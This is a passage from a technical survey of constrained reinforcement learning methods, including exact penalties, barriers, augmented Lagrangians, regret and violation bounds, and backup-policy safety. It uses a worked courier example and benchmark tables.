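The ReLU penalty is named after max(0, x), a function common in neural networks. Its slope jumps from 0 to κ at the budget, so the penalised objective can have its maximum exactly there. The penalty is therefore exact, meaning that maximising the penalised objective solves the constrained problem at a finite κ.

The proof is short. Let λ* be the right multiplier and J* the best reward within budget. By strong duality, J_r(π) − λ*v is at most J* for every policy. If κ is greater than λ* and π is over budget, then

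J_r(π) − κv < J_r(π) − λ*v ≤ J*.

Every policy over budget therefore scores less than the best policy within budget, which incurs no penalty and scores J*. With several budgets, κ must exceed the largest multiplier.

In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) built the algorithm P3O on this result. Their theorem allows κ to equal the largest multiplier, but the courier example shows why κ must be larger. At κ = 8, every policy that takes the short route at least 40 per cent of the time scores 7.6, so the solver may return "always short". In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) prove the result for κ strictly greater than the largest multiplier.

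The proof also assumes that the best policy within budget maximises the Lagrangian, which may not be true for the policies a given network can represent. Suppose the courier can use only deterministic policies. The multiplier that minimises the dual function is still 8, but at κ = 10 the short route scores 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 and the long route scores 6. The short route, which is unsafe, therefore scores higher until κ passes 13.3.

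P3O starts from the same local problem as CPO. It moves the cost constraint into the objective, so each update maximises

E[A_r(s, a)] − κ max(0, E[A_c(s, a)] + (1 − γ)(J_c(π_k) − b)),

where the states come from the current policy π_k and the actions from the new one. PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio, replaces CPO's explicit limit on the size of the update. P3O needs no matrix inverse and no separate recovery procedure when the policy is over budget.

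The penalty factor κ multiplies the prediction error from using the old policy's states. Zhang and colleagues show that with m constraints the error in the objective is, at worst, proportional to κm√δ, where δ is the divergence between the old and new policies. So κ must exceed an unknown multiplier, but not by too much. Their program can either raise κ gradually within each update or rescale the advantages to a standard range, after which a fixed κ worked well across their tasks.

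They compared P3O with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, the method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross. In the AntCircle task, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving around a wide circle but must stay within a narrower area. In PointGather, a simpler robot collects apples and avoids bombs.

| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (budget 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (budget 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
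| P3O | 253.92 | 46.18 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.45 | 57.66 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.82 | 27.71 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.08 | 34.50 | 3.14 | 0.51 |

P3O achieved the highest reward on both tasks. On AntCircle, some of its lead over the two multiplier methods probably comes from using more of the cost budget, since PPO-Lagrangian used only a little over half of it. This doesn't explain its lead on PointGather, where the three methods had nearly equal costs. Each figure is an average of only five runs.

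One navigation task limited two costs at once, to 25 for ground hazards and 20 for collisions with pillars. Versions of P3O that constrained only one cost kept it within its limit but exceeded the other limit. The full version ended within both limits but earned a lower reward. At the start of training it exceeded only the hazard limit, because a robot moving at random rarely reaches a pillar.

### Switching between reward and cost

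CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, uses no penalty weight. When the measured cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, it updates the policy to increase reward. Otherwise it updates the policy only to reduce cost.

For the courier, a plain gradient step of size 0.01 raises p by 0.04 when it is taken to increase reward and lowers p by 0.005 when it is taken to reduce damage. With exact measurements and no tolerance, p eventually moves between 0.395 and 0.44. Damage never exceeds the budget by more than 0.02, but each reward step takes eight cost steps to undo, so the policy is over budget after about eight updates in nine. It therefore matters which of these policies the program returns.

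A ReLU penalty also switches at the budget, but its steps above the budget still include the reward. With κ = 80 and the same step size, p rises by 0.04 below the budget and falls by 0.36 above it. A courier slightly over budget is therefore sent almost all the way back to the long route and takes nine steps to return. With κ = 10, the downward step is only 0.01. An exact penalty places the objective's maximum at the solution of the constrained problem, but a program with a fixed step size may only hover near it.

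### Barriers and the central path

A barrier penalises the policy before it reaches its budget. The logarithm in the table goes to minus infinity as the unused budget shrinks to zero, so the maximiser always stays within budget. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2020) adds such a term to a policy gradient objective. Zhang and colleagues object that the penalty can cause numerical trouble as it grows without limit, and that IPO needs a starting policy that is already within budget. The second objection matters in practice because an untrained robot often exceeds its budget.

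The barrier also changes the solution. With t = 0.8, the courier leaves 0.1 of the budget unused and takes the short route only 20 per cent of the time, which gives a reward of 6.8.

In general, a barrier of weight t reduces the reward by at most t for each constraint. To see this for one constraint, let π maximise the barrier objective over all randomised policies. Then π also maximises the weighted reward with λ = t/(−v), so the dual function at that λ equals J_r(π) + λ(−v) = J_r(π) + t. The dual function is never below J*, so J_r(π) is at least J* − t. For the courier, the loss is exactly t.

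Lowering t reduces the bias but makes the barrier harder to work with. At t = 0.08 the courier's solution is only 0.01 under budget, so a measurement error of that size can make the program take the logarithm of zero.

As t falls, the barrier's solutions trace a curve called the central path, which approaches the constrained optimum from inside the budget. For the courier it is p = 0.4 − t/4, for t up to 1.6. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf designed Central Path PPO, or C3PO, to stay near this path without using a logarithm. Let u_k = b − J_c(π_k) be the unused budget of the current policy. Each update maximises

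E[A_r(s, a)] − κ max(0, E[A_c(s, a)] − min(u_k, w u_k)),

with the advantages scaled so that E[A_c] is the predicted change in expected cost. The fraction w lies between 0 and 1. An update can therefore use only a share w of the unused budget before it incurs the penalty. If the policy is already over budget, u_k is negative, the minimum is u_k itself, and the objective becomes P3O's. Setting w = 1 gives P3O everywhere.

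With w = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, a courier who starts with the long route and uses the full allowance at each update still has about half of the budget unspent after 14 updates, and a tenth after 45. The unspent part keeps shrinking towards zero, so in the limit the method avoids the bias of a fixed barrier.

Milosevic and colleagues argue that this gradual approach can also increase the final reward, because a network that reaches the limit too early may settle into a poor local optimum there. They trained C3PO for 10 million steps on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a budget of 25 and five runs per task. The table compares C3PO with the highest-reward policy that met the budget on average from four other methods: CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and C-TRPO, an earlier trust-region method by the same researchers.

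| Task | C3PO reward | C3PO cost | Best rival within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 | 15.0 | 3,019 (C-TRPO) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 | 13.3 | 3,033 (PPO-Lagrangian) |
| Humanoid | 5,389 | 1.2 | 5,877 (PID) |
| Hopper | 1,674 | 9.9 | 1,657 (PID) |
| CarButton | 2.3 | 53.4 | −1.2 (PID) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 37.9 | 19.3 (C-TRPO) |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 | 5.0 | 29.8 (CPO) |
| PointPush | 4.5 | 20.2 | 1.0 (PID) |

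C3PO went over budget on two of the eight tasks. On three of the other six it earned more reward than these rivals, but its lead was large only on PointPush, where its results varied a lot between runs. On Humanoid it used almost none of its budget and earned less than all four rivals. The benefit of staying within budget therefore seems to depend on the task.

The argument for approaching the limit gradually also seems to conflict with Spoor and colleagues' finding that an agent can do better if it learns the task before the penalty builds up. The two may be compatible, since C3PO also changes κ on a linear schedule, so an agent could learn under a light penalty at first and still approach the limit slowly.

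### The trouble with large weights

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) object that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large penalty factors, and otherwise produce policies that are too cautious or keep violating the constraint. The courier example suggests how both failures can happen even when κ is above λ*.

Suppose the program's estimate of excess damage has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, independent of the error in the gradient. A ReLU penalty applies the weight κ whenever the estimate is positive, so the average weight is κ times the chance of a positive estimate. The courier settles where this average is 8. With κ = 80 the chance must be 10 per cent, which puts the true damage 1.28σ under budget. With κ = 10 the chance must be 80 per cent, which puts it 0.84σ over budget. Only κ = 16 puts the true damage on budget, and a designer who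 doesn't know λ* cannot choose that value in advance. The exactness theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the true expected cost rather than a noisy estimate.

Large factors also amplify noise in the updates. The weight multiplies the cost part of the gradient, so doubling the weight quadruples that part's variance. With a quadratic penalty at κ = 800, an error of 0.05 in the measured damage can change the weight by 40, five times the weight of 8 that the courier needs.

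The answer in *CSPO* (short for constraint-sensitive policy optimisation) is to keep an ordinary multiplier for the long run and add a temporary penalty whose strength depends on how sharply cost responds to the policy's parameters θ. Let g(θ) be the predicted excess cost. To first order, the smallest parameter change that brings a violating policy back to budget is

Δθ = −g ∇g / ‖∇g‖².

The change is small where cost is steep and large where it is flat. CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the excess, since gradient estimates are noisy. It adds the penalty (α/2) max(0, g)² / ‖∇g‖² to the loss, with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero, and holds the denominator fixed during each round of updates. The total weight on cost is then

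λ + α max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖².

For a courier 0.1 over budget, the gradient of damage with respect to p is 0.5, so with α = 1 the extra weight is 0.1 / 0.5² = 0.4. In a gradient step of size 1, this extra weight lowers p by 0.2, which removes the 0.1 excess exactly. The rest of the weight comes from λ, which balances the reward. The extra term works like the proportional part of a PID controller, except that its gain is set automatically.

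The added term and its gradient are zero at the budget, so the penalty doesn't shift the solution. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the new problem has the same solutions to the first-order optimality conditions as the original. They also prove that their method gets within ε of such a point in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁶. Such a point may be a poor local optimum, so this does not guarantee a nearly optimal policy. In tests on navigation and walking tasks, they report that their method returned to safety faster and achieved higher rewards within budget than multiplier or penalty methods.

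### Adding a multiplier to the penalty

The augmented Lagrangian method removes the need for a large factor in another way. Its objective is

L_β(π, λ) = J_r(π) − [max(0, λ + βv)² − λ²] / (2β).

As long as λ + βv is positive, this equals J_r(π) − λv − (β/2)v², the Lagrangian with a quadratic penalty added. The solver maximises it for a fixed λ, and the outer loop then sets

λ ← max(0, λ + βv).

The right side is also the weight on cost at the end of the solve, so each round starts with the weight that the previous one reached. The multiplier then supplies the weight that the penalty could supply only while the constraint was violated, so the violation can fall to zero.

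With β = 40 and λ = 0, the first solve is a plain quadratic penalty and leaves the courier 8/40 = 0.2 over budget. The update raises λ to 40 × 0.2 = 8. The second solve maximises 7.6 − 20v² near the budget, which gives v = 0 and p = 0.4. The solver returns this random policy directly, so no mixture is needed.

The method also works with a smaller β. The earlier subgradient run with a step size of 10 cycled indefinitely. But under an augmented Lagrangian with β = 10, λ moves from the same start of 0.5 to 3.5, 6.5 and then 8, where it stays. As λ approaches 8, the quadratic term lets the solver return a policy between the two routes, so the violation and the next change in λ both shrink.

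Measurement noise does less harm here than with the ReLU penalty. Near the solution, the weight 8 + 40v changes in proportion to the measured damage, so overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. For example, a measurement error of 0.05 changes the weight by 2. Zhang, Yang and colleagues combine the same quadratic term with their network of state-wise multipliers.

### A guarantee for the final policy

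Lu, Lin and colleagues published a general version of this method for CMDPs in May 2026, with a guarantee for the last policy rather than a mixture. Their multiplier takes half the usual step:

λ ← ½ [λ + max(0, λ + βv)].

For the courier with β = 40, λ therefore rises from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, and the excess damage halves each time, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05. When a policy is comfortably within budget, the rule halves λ instead of cutting it to zero.

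The guarantee holds even when each round's problem is solved only approximately, provided that the error in round t shrinks in proportion to 1/t². After T rounds, the final policy's lost reward and excess cost are both at most proportional to 1/√T. Reducing both to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

Solving each round is the harder part, because the objective is concave in the occupancy measure but not in the policy's action probabilities. For policies stored as a table, Lu and colleagues use projected Q-ascent. In each state, this method adds a multiple of each action's estimated value to that action's probability, then replaces the results with the nearest valid set of probabilities. It estimates the values using the current weight on cost, which it recalculates after each step.

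This search cannot get stuck at a policy that falls short of the best. Every point on the straight line from the current policy's occupancy measure to the best policy's corresponds to some policy. Because the objective is concave, its value along the line is at least the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. A policy that falls short of the best therefore always has better policies nearby. The error after K steps is at most proportional to 1/K.

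The total work follows from these two rates. Round t must be solved to an error of about 1/t², which takes on the order of t² steps, so T rounds take on the order of T³. Since T grows as 1/ε², the total is on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. Ignoring constants, reaching ε = 0.1 takes 100 rounds and about 340,000 evaluations, and halving ε multiplies the number of evaluations by 64.

The proof assumes that every state has a probability of at least ρ_min of being the starting state, and the bound on the number of inner steps grows with 1/ρ_min². With 1,000 states, this factor is at least a million. Lu and colleagues name it as a main limitation. Faster rates for the last policy exist when the program can store a table, but the augmented Lagrangian extends more easily to larger problems.

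For log-linear policies, which calculate action probabilities from a fixed set of features, the same rate holds if the features can represent each intermediate policy with an error on the order of ε¹⁶ or less. (The paper prints 1/ε¹⁶, but its own bound requires ε¹⁶.) At ε = 0.1 the permitted error is 10⁻¹⁶, again without constants, so the theorem covers only features that can represent these policies almost perfectly.

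In small experiments, the method needed far less work than the bound suggests. On a 21-state grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff too often, it converged smoothly to the optimum in ten rounds of 100 inner steps, while a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating. The researchers tried only three settings of their own method and between 16 and 75 settings of several competing methods. With features in place of a table, PPO-Lagrangian, which has no guarantee, did about as well as the new method.

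### Results on walking robots

The deep version runs the same loop with a neural network and uses either PPO or SPMA, a newer policy gradient algorithm, as the inner solver. Lu and colleagues tested it on three Safety-Gymnasium robots with speed limits and a cost budget of 25. All methods had 10 million samples. Each entry gives the final policy's return, then its average cost minus the budget.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
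|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian, SPMA | 3,202 (−2.7) | 2,933 (−0.7) | 1,687 (−6.1) |
| Augmented Lagrangian, PPO | 3,043 (+2.4) | 2,934 (−7.1) | 1,644 (−9.9) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,224 (−5.0) | 3,010 (−7.7) | 1,675 (−6.6) |
| CPO | 3,011 (−11.3) | 2,686 (+6.2) | 1,683 (+3.9) |

The new method is roughly as good as the established ones here, but not better. In the fairest comparison, between the two methods that use PPO, the ordinary multiplier earned slightly more reward on all three robots, even though the researchers had removed from the baselines the division by 1 + λ, which they regard as a heuristic without theoretical support.

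Lu and colleagues say that the SPMA version met the constraints most consistently. Their results support this in the comparison with CPO, whose worst measured cost was 68.6 over budget on HalfCheetah, but are mixed in the comparison with PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian's worst cost was within budget on Ant and HalfCheetah, where the SPMA version's worst costs were 7.2 and 1.9 over. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian's worst cost was 7.7 over budget and the SPMA version's was 2.7 under.

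The deep version also departs from the theorem, in which β alone determines the multiplier's step, leaving the designer one less setting to tune. In the robot experiments the multiplier has its own step size, chosen by a search over four values from 0.0001 to 0.1, and each round consists of only ten policy updates. The SPMA version was the more sensitive of the two to this step size, so a designer still has to tune it.

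## Constraint violations during learning, 2020 to 2026

Training outside a simulator can cause real damage even if it ends with a safe policy. Theorists measure this damage by adding up the constraint violations of the policy used in each episode.

### Adding up violations

Suppose the agent plays K episodes, using policy π_k in episode k. Its reward regret and its cumulative violation are

Σ (J* − J_r(π_k)) and Σ (J_c(π_k) − b),

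where J* is still the best reward within budget. (The regret of the multiplier player in the game between policy and multiplier is a separate quantity.) With several budgets, the violation is the largest of the sums. If both quantities grow more slowly than K, the averages per episode shrink to zero.

These sums are called weak because a cautious episode can offset a harmful one. The strong versions count only the shortfalls and the overshoots:

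Σ max(0, J* − J_r(π_k)) and Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − b).

The weak and strong violations differ in the courier's five-round multiplier cycle. Two short-route days are each 0.3 over budget and three long-route days are each 0.2 under it, so the weak violation over the cycle is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The strong violation counts only the days over budget, so it is 0.6 per cycle, or an average of 0.12 per episode. Because the cycle repeats forever, the strong violation keeps growing, reaching 120 after 1,000 deliveries. The same gap appears in reward, where the weak regret is zero and the strong regret is 0.96 per episode.

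Whether offsetting is acceptable depends on who bears the harm. Over five days the cycle causes an expected damage of 1, the same as the optimal random policy, so a firm that owns all the parcels might not mind it, but a customer who knows that today is a short-route day might. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving very carefully tomorrow does not make up for crashing the car into a wall today.

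### Learning by optimism

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020), the agent starts without knowing the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. It estimates them from its own experience and acts on the most favourable values consistent with the data. After taking an action in a state n times, the agent plans with the average observed cost minus a margin of error on the order of 1/√n.

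Optimistic cost estimates keep the best safe policy among the candidates in every episode. They also limit violations. If a plan satisfies the budget under these estimates, its true cost can exceed the budget by at most the error in the estimates, and each episode that violates the constraint adds data that reduce this error.

The courier knows everything except the short route's true damage, which is 0.5. With an accurate average and a margin of 0.1, the courier subtracts the margin and plans for damage of 0.4, takes the short route half of the time, and exceeds the budget by 0.05. With a margin of 0.01, the overshoot is about 0.004. Errors that shrink as 1/√k add up to about 2√K over K episodes, so 10,000 episodes would give a total of about 200, or 0.02 per episode.

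Efroni and colleagues analyse four algorithms of this kind, for problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode.

| Algorithm | Main work in each episode | Violation bounded |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Linear programme with about S²AH unknowns | Strong |
| OptCMDP-bonus | Linear programme with about SAH unknowns | Strong |
| OptDual-CMDP | One unconstrained problem, by dynamic programming | Weak |
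| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Evaluation of the current policy and one small update | Weak |

All four bounds grow as √K. For the linear-programming algorithms, both strong quantities are at most on the order of H²S√(AK). *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the bound in this form, while the 2020 paper omits A. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, OptCMDP must solve a linear programme with about 400,000 unknowns in every episode. OptCMDP-bonus reduces this to about 4,000 by incorporating the uncertainty about transitions into the costs, but a part of its bound that does not depend on K is much larger.

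The two multiplier algorithms avoid linear programmes and scale better, which is why most practical methods resemble them. However, they assume Slater's condition, that some policy stays strictly under the budget, whereas the linear programmes only require that some policy meet it.

Efroni and colleagues believe that the weaker guarantee comes from dual gradient descent itself and not from their proof. The courier example supports this view, because even with a perfect model and a tiny step size, the dual algorithm would keep switching between the two routes, and the strong violation would still be 0.12 per episode. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a multiplier method could do better.

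### Stopping the offsets

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first partial answer by changing the objective. It combined optimism with the augmented Lagrangian, which does not keep switching between the routes. The resulting algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, has strong regret and strong violation on the order of √K.

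The multiplier update explains why the violations fade. If η_k is the step size in episode k and v_k the excess cost under the optimistic model, the usual rule implies that

v_k ≤ (λ_{k+1} − λ_k) / η_k.

The proof shows that λ_k grows at most in proportion to k, while the step size η_k grows as k^2.5, so the overshoot from imperfect optimisation shrinks at least as fast as k^(−1.5). Errors in the model shrink more slowly and account for the √K.

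One drawback of the algorithm is the computation it requires. It solves each inner problem through a series of unconstrained ones, as for other curved objectives. The required accuracy rises with the step size, and the bound on the number of these unconstrained problems in episode k grows as k⁵, so doubling the episode number multiplies the bound by 32.

The algorithm also needs a known policy that is strictly within budget, and a lower bound on its slack ξ. It runs this policy for an initial period so that every later model leaves the policy some slack, which keeps the right multiplier from becoming too large. This period grows as 1/ξ² when the slack is small. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, at most 10 possible successors to each action and a slack of 1, the formula gives about 160 million episodes if the program aims to keep half the slack, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent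 violates no constraints during these episodes, but it gets only the safe policy's reward.

The 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues presents a primal-dual algorithm that rewards randomness in the policy and shrinks the multiplier slightly at each update. This regularisation damps the oscillation. Each episode again requires only policy evaluations and a small update, and the designer no longer has to supply a safe policy. A policy with slack must still exist, and the theorem's step size and multiplier cap both depend on the amount of slack, so a designer who wants the guarantee needs some idea of that amount.

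The algorithm gives up speed. Its strong regret and violation over K episodes grow as K^0.93 (K^(13/14) before rounding), so the average violation falls only as K^(−1/14), and halving it takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. Under a √K bound, halving it takes four times as many.

The simulation results are more encouraging than this rate. On a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and constraint conflicted, the ordinary primal-dual method kept violating the constraint while the regularised one settled down. Changing the ordinary method's learning rate altered the speed of its oscillations but did not make them smaller. The ordinary method did better on the weak measure, which shows that this measure is a poor guide to individual episodes. However, Müller and colleagues chose the settings by experiment, because those in the theorem would have needed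 many episodes to show a benefit.

Later in 2024, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) presented a policy-optimisation method that reaches the √K rate on both strong measures. The method updates the policy with an algorithm designed for unconstrained problems whose rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. This suits a weighted reward, which changes whenever λ does. The multiplier update also accounts for uncertainty in the estimated costs.

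### Tightening the budget

To keep the policy within the true limit, a designer can give the algorithm a lower one. If the courier plans with a limit of 0.15 instead of 0.2, the best share of short-route deliveries falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the reward from 7.6 to 7.2. Actual damage can then exceed the estimate by up to 0.05 without breaking the true limit.

The loss is easy to bound. Let π₀ be a policy with slack ξ, and tighten the budget by Δ. Mixing the best policy π* with π₀, and giving π₀ a weight of Δ/ξ, lowers the cost by at least Δ when π* is exactly on budget. It costs

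(Δ/ξ) (J* − J_r(π₀))

in reward. For the courier this is (0.05 / 0.2) × 1.6 = 0.4, which is the actual loss. If the long route itself caused a damage of 0.19, the slack would be 0.01 and no policy could meet the tighter limit.

Tightening the budget by a margin does not stop oscillation. A courier who alternates between pure routes to meet a limit of 0.15 on average still takes the short route three days in ten, and exceeds the real budget by 0.3 each time. The strong violation falls only from 0.12 to 0.09 per episode. In 2022 Bai and co-authors used a tightened budget in a primal-dual method to get zero constraint violation with on the order of 1/ε² samples, where ε is the permitted loss of reward. Müller and colleagues list that work among those with only weak guarantees, so its claim of zero violation does not apply to every policy run during learning.

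The slack also determines how much data a safe final policy needs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so keeping the loss below ε may require a margin as small as Δ = (1 − γ)ξε. The estimation error must then fit inside Δ. Because errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, this multiplies the amount of data by

(ε/Δ)² = 1 / ((1 − γ)² ξ²).

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári found the same factor in 2022. With S states and A actions, their method needs on the order of SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples if the final policy may slightly exceed the budget, and SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ξ²ε²) if it must strictly obey it. They also proved that no method can avoid the dependence on the slack ξ in the strict case. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, the second bound is 400 times the first. Their samples come from a simulator that the program can query at any state and action, so the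 result covers the safety of the final policy but does not limit harm during training.

Tightening the budget, combined with a strong bound, makes most training episodes strictly safe. If the strong violation is at most K^α, then at most K^α/Δ episodes can exceed the tightened budget by Δ or more, and all the others are within the real one. Müller and colleagues suggest a margin on the order of K^((α−1)/2), which leaves a share of unsafe episodes of the same order. For K = 10,000 and a √K bound, the margin and the unsafe share are both 0.1, ignoring constants. At their own rate of K^(13/14), both are about 0.72. A margin of 0.72 is more than three times the courier's budget, so the guarantee has little practical value at that rate.

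A fixed margin also keeps reducing reward after the errors have shrunk. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) combines regularisation with a margin that decays over time, and reports a strong violation that stays nearly constant as the episodes accumulate. This is plausible because later episodes add nothing to the total violation if the margin always exceeds the remaining error. The paper's convergence lemma bounds the distance from the regularised solution by a shrinking fraction of the initial distance, plus terms for the step size and errors in the model. The constants in this bound grow as the slack shrinks.

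### Safety from the first episode

None of these methods can guarantee that every training episode is safe. An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot tell that an action is harmful before trying it, so a stronger guarantee requires some prior knowledge.

Yu and colleagues assume that the agent knows one policy π₀ that stays within budget, along with its expected cost. Their algorithm, DOPE+, uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. To the average observed cost, it adds one margin for errors in the cost and another for errors in the transition probabilities. With high probability, any policy that meets the budget under these inflated costs also meets it in reality. A courier with an accurate average and a margin of 0.1 would plan as if the short route caused a damage of 0.6 and take it one time in three. The average damage would be 0.17, which is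 within the limit, and the reward would be 7.33.

Its slack limits how fast such an agent can learn. Suppose the courier knows that the long route is harmless and that no delivery can cause more than 1 unit of damage. Taking the short route one day in five is safe whatever its true damage, so the courier can start exploring on the first day. If the long route had an expected damage of 0.19, the courier could try the short one only about one day in 81.

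The reward regret of DOPE+ has the same dependence. It is at most on the order of

H^2.5 S√(AK) / (b − J_c(π₀)),

an improvement of √H over the best earlier bound, from a method called DOPE. If the slack is proportional to H, the result is within a factor of √S of the lower bound for unconstrained learning.

The improvement replaces a coefficient of 2H in the margin with 8√H, which is smaller only when an episode has more than 16 steps. The new margin also contains a term of 10,000 H²S² divided by the number of visits, not counting a squared logarithmic factor. With H = 10 steps and S = 100 states, that term alone exceeds the highest possible cost of an episode until the agent has taken the same action in the same state about a billion times. Used as written, the formula would make the agent far too cautious to learn much.

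Ma and co-authors addressed this excess of caution in 2022 with the conservative and adaptive penalty (CAP). Their agent learns a model of the environment and replaces the predicted cost c with c + κu, where u measures the model's uncertainty. An outer loop can treat this sum like any other cost, so an ordinary solver could maximise r − λ(c + κu). If κu covers the model's errors, policies whose inflated cost stays within the budget are safe in the real environment, including those used during training.

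CAP adjusts κ according to the costs it measures, rather than fixing it by a worst-case formula. If the courier's model predicts a damage of 0.4 for the short route with an uncertainty of 0.1, then at κ = 0.5 the courier plans with 0.45 and ends up 0.022 over budget. Raising κ to 1 gives the correct figure of 0.5. But the courier finds out that κ is too low only by damaging parcels, so adaptation gives up part of the guarantee that a sufficiently large fixed κ would provide. Ma and co-authors tested CAP on tasks with numerical states and tasks with images, and reported fewer violations and faster learning than earlier safe methods.

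### Letting a backup policy take over

A limit on expected total cost still permits a disastrous step if it is rare enough. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) instead requires the cost of every step to stay below a limit. An action that is harmless now can lead to a state with no safe way out, so the algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode and allows only actions whose possible next states all have a safe continuation. It requires prior knowledge of which next states are possible, but not their probabilities, and one known safe set of paths to start from. The reward regret grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes, and a lower bound shows that the regret must depend to some extent on a safety-related parameter of the problem.

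SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng introduced in 2021, limits the probability of entering an unsafe state while using an ordinary solver for the learning. The designer supplies a backup policy and an estimate of each action's risk if the backup takes over afterwards. Before the agent acts, SAILR compares the proposed action's risk with the risk of following the backup immediately. If the difference, which is the action's advantage measured in cost, exceeds a threshold η, the backup takes control.

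For example, a robot may be close to a wall. The chance of a crash is 1 per cent if the backup brakes now, and 6 per cent if the robot first takes another step forward. With a threshold of 2 percentage points, SAILR would intervene. For the learner, the episode then ends with a penalty, as if the forbidden action had led to a dead end. This turns the task into one unconstrained problem with a modified reward and modified transitions, which any standard algorithm can try to solve without searching for a multiplier. Because the learner is penalised whenever the backup steps in, it should come to avoid the forbidden actions, and the final policy can run without the backup.

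The threshold η limits the harm during training. If the risk estimates are exact, each action that passes the test adds at most η to the backup's own risk, so an episode of H steps adds at most Hη. A threshold of 0.001 over 100 steps can add at most 10 percentage points. If the backup is safe and the estimates are good, the limit holds from the first episode, however poor the learner is. In experiments, Wagener and co-authors found far fewer violations during training than with standard constrained methods, and the final policies performed well without intervention.

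A test on single actions has a drawback in the courier example, because no threshold lets the courier use the short route two days in five. If the long route is the backup and damage is the risk, the short route's advantage is 0.5. A threshold below 0.5 rules out the short route completely, giving a reward of 6, while a higher threshold permits it every day.

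## Cases a weighted reward cannot solve, 2021 to 2026

At each step of the outer loop, the solver maximizes a single weighted reward. The courier's two routes tie at λ = 8, so even the right weight may produce the wrong policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, gives a more extreme case and concludes that the multiplier should keep changing after training. Other researchers have replaced the expected budget with limits on individual episodes, so the agent must track how much of the budget it has used.

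### A patrol with three regions

An agent moves between regions R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. Its goal is to spend as much time as possible in R0 while spending at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2. These two minimums can be written as limits on costs. Each step outside R1 adds 1 to one cost, each step outside R2 adds 1 to another, and the long-run average of each cost must not exceed 2/3.

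The requirements leave at most a third of the time for R0. An agent that always chooses between its two available moves with equal probability spends exactly a third of its time in each region, so this policy is optimal.

Now give the two costs the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Apart from a constant, the weighted reward pays 1 for a step in R0, λ₁ for a step in R1 and λ₂ for a step in R2. These are the main cases:

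| Weights | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R0 at every chance | Half the time in R0, so R1 and R2 cannot both get a third |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R1 | No time in R2 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R2 | No time in R1 |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Every policy earns the same |

The optimal multipliers are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. The dual function there equals 1/3, the optimal value of the constrained problem, so there is no duality gap. The optimal policy maximises the weighted reward, but so does every other policy, including staying in R1 forever, so a solver given these weights cannot distinguish the optimal policy from the rest.

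Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such problems are common. Whenever only a random policy solves the constrained problem, at least two policies must tie for best at the right weights, because an ordinary MDP never requires a random policy. An agent with a memory could also meet both requirements exactly, without randomness, by repeating the sequence R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2.

### One policy for every multiplier

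Their remedy gives the agent a memory of this kind by making the multiplier λ part of the state, so the policy network takes it as an extra input. Training samples states and multipliers together and uses an ordinary solver to maximise the weighted reward for every λ. After training, the network stays fixed. The agent starts with λ at zero and updates it every T₀ steps with the usual rule, using the costs it has just measured.

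Each multiplier measures how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. When the agent has neglected R1 for long enough, R1's multiplier, λ₁, rises above 1 and the policy switches to staying in R1. Drawing one policy from a mixture would not work here because the task never restarts, so an agent that drew "stay in R1" would never leave.

The guarantee concerns the agent's actual run. Suppose some policy has slack in every constraint and the network has learned a best policy for every λ. Then, with probability 1, the long-run average of each cost is within its budget. The expected long-run reward is at least

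J* − ηB²/2,

where η is the step size of the multiplier and B the largest possible gap between a step's cost and the budget. For the courier, with η = 10 and B = 0.3, the loss is at most 0.45.

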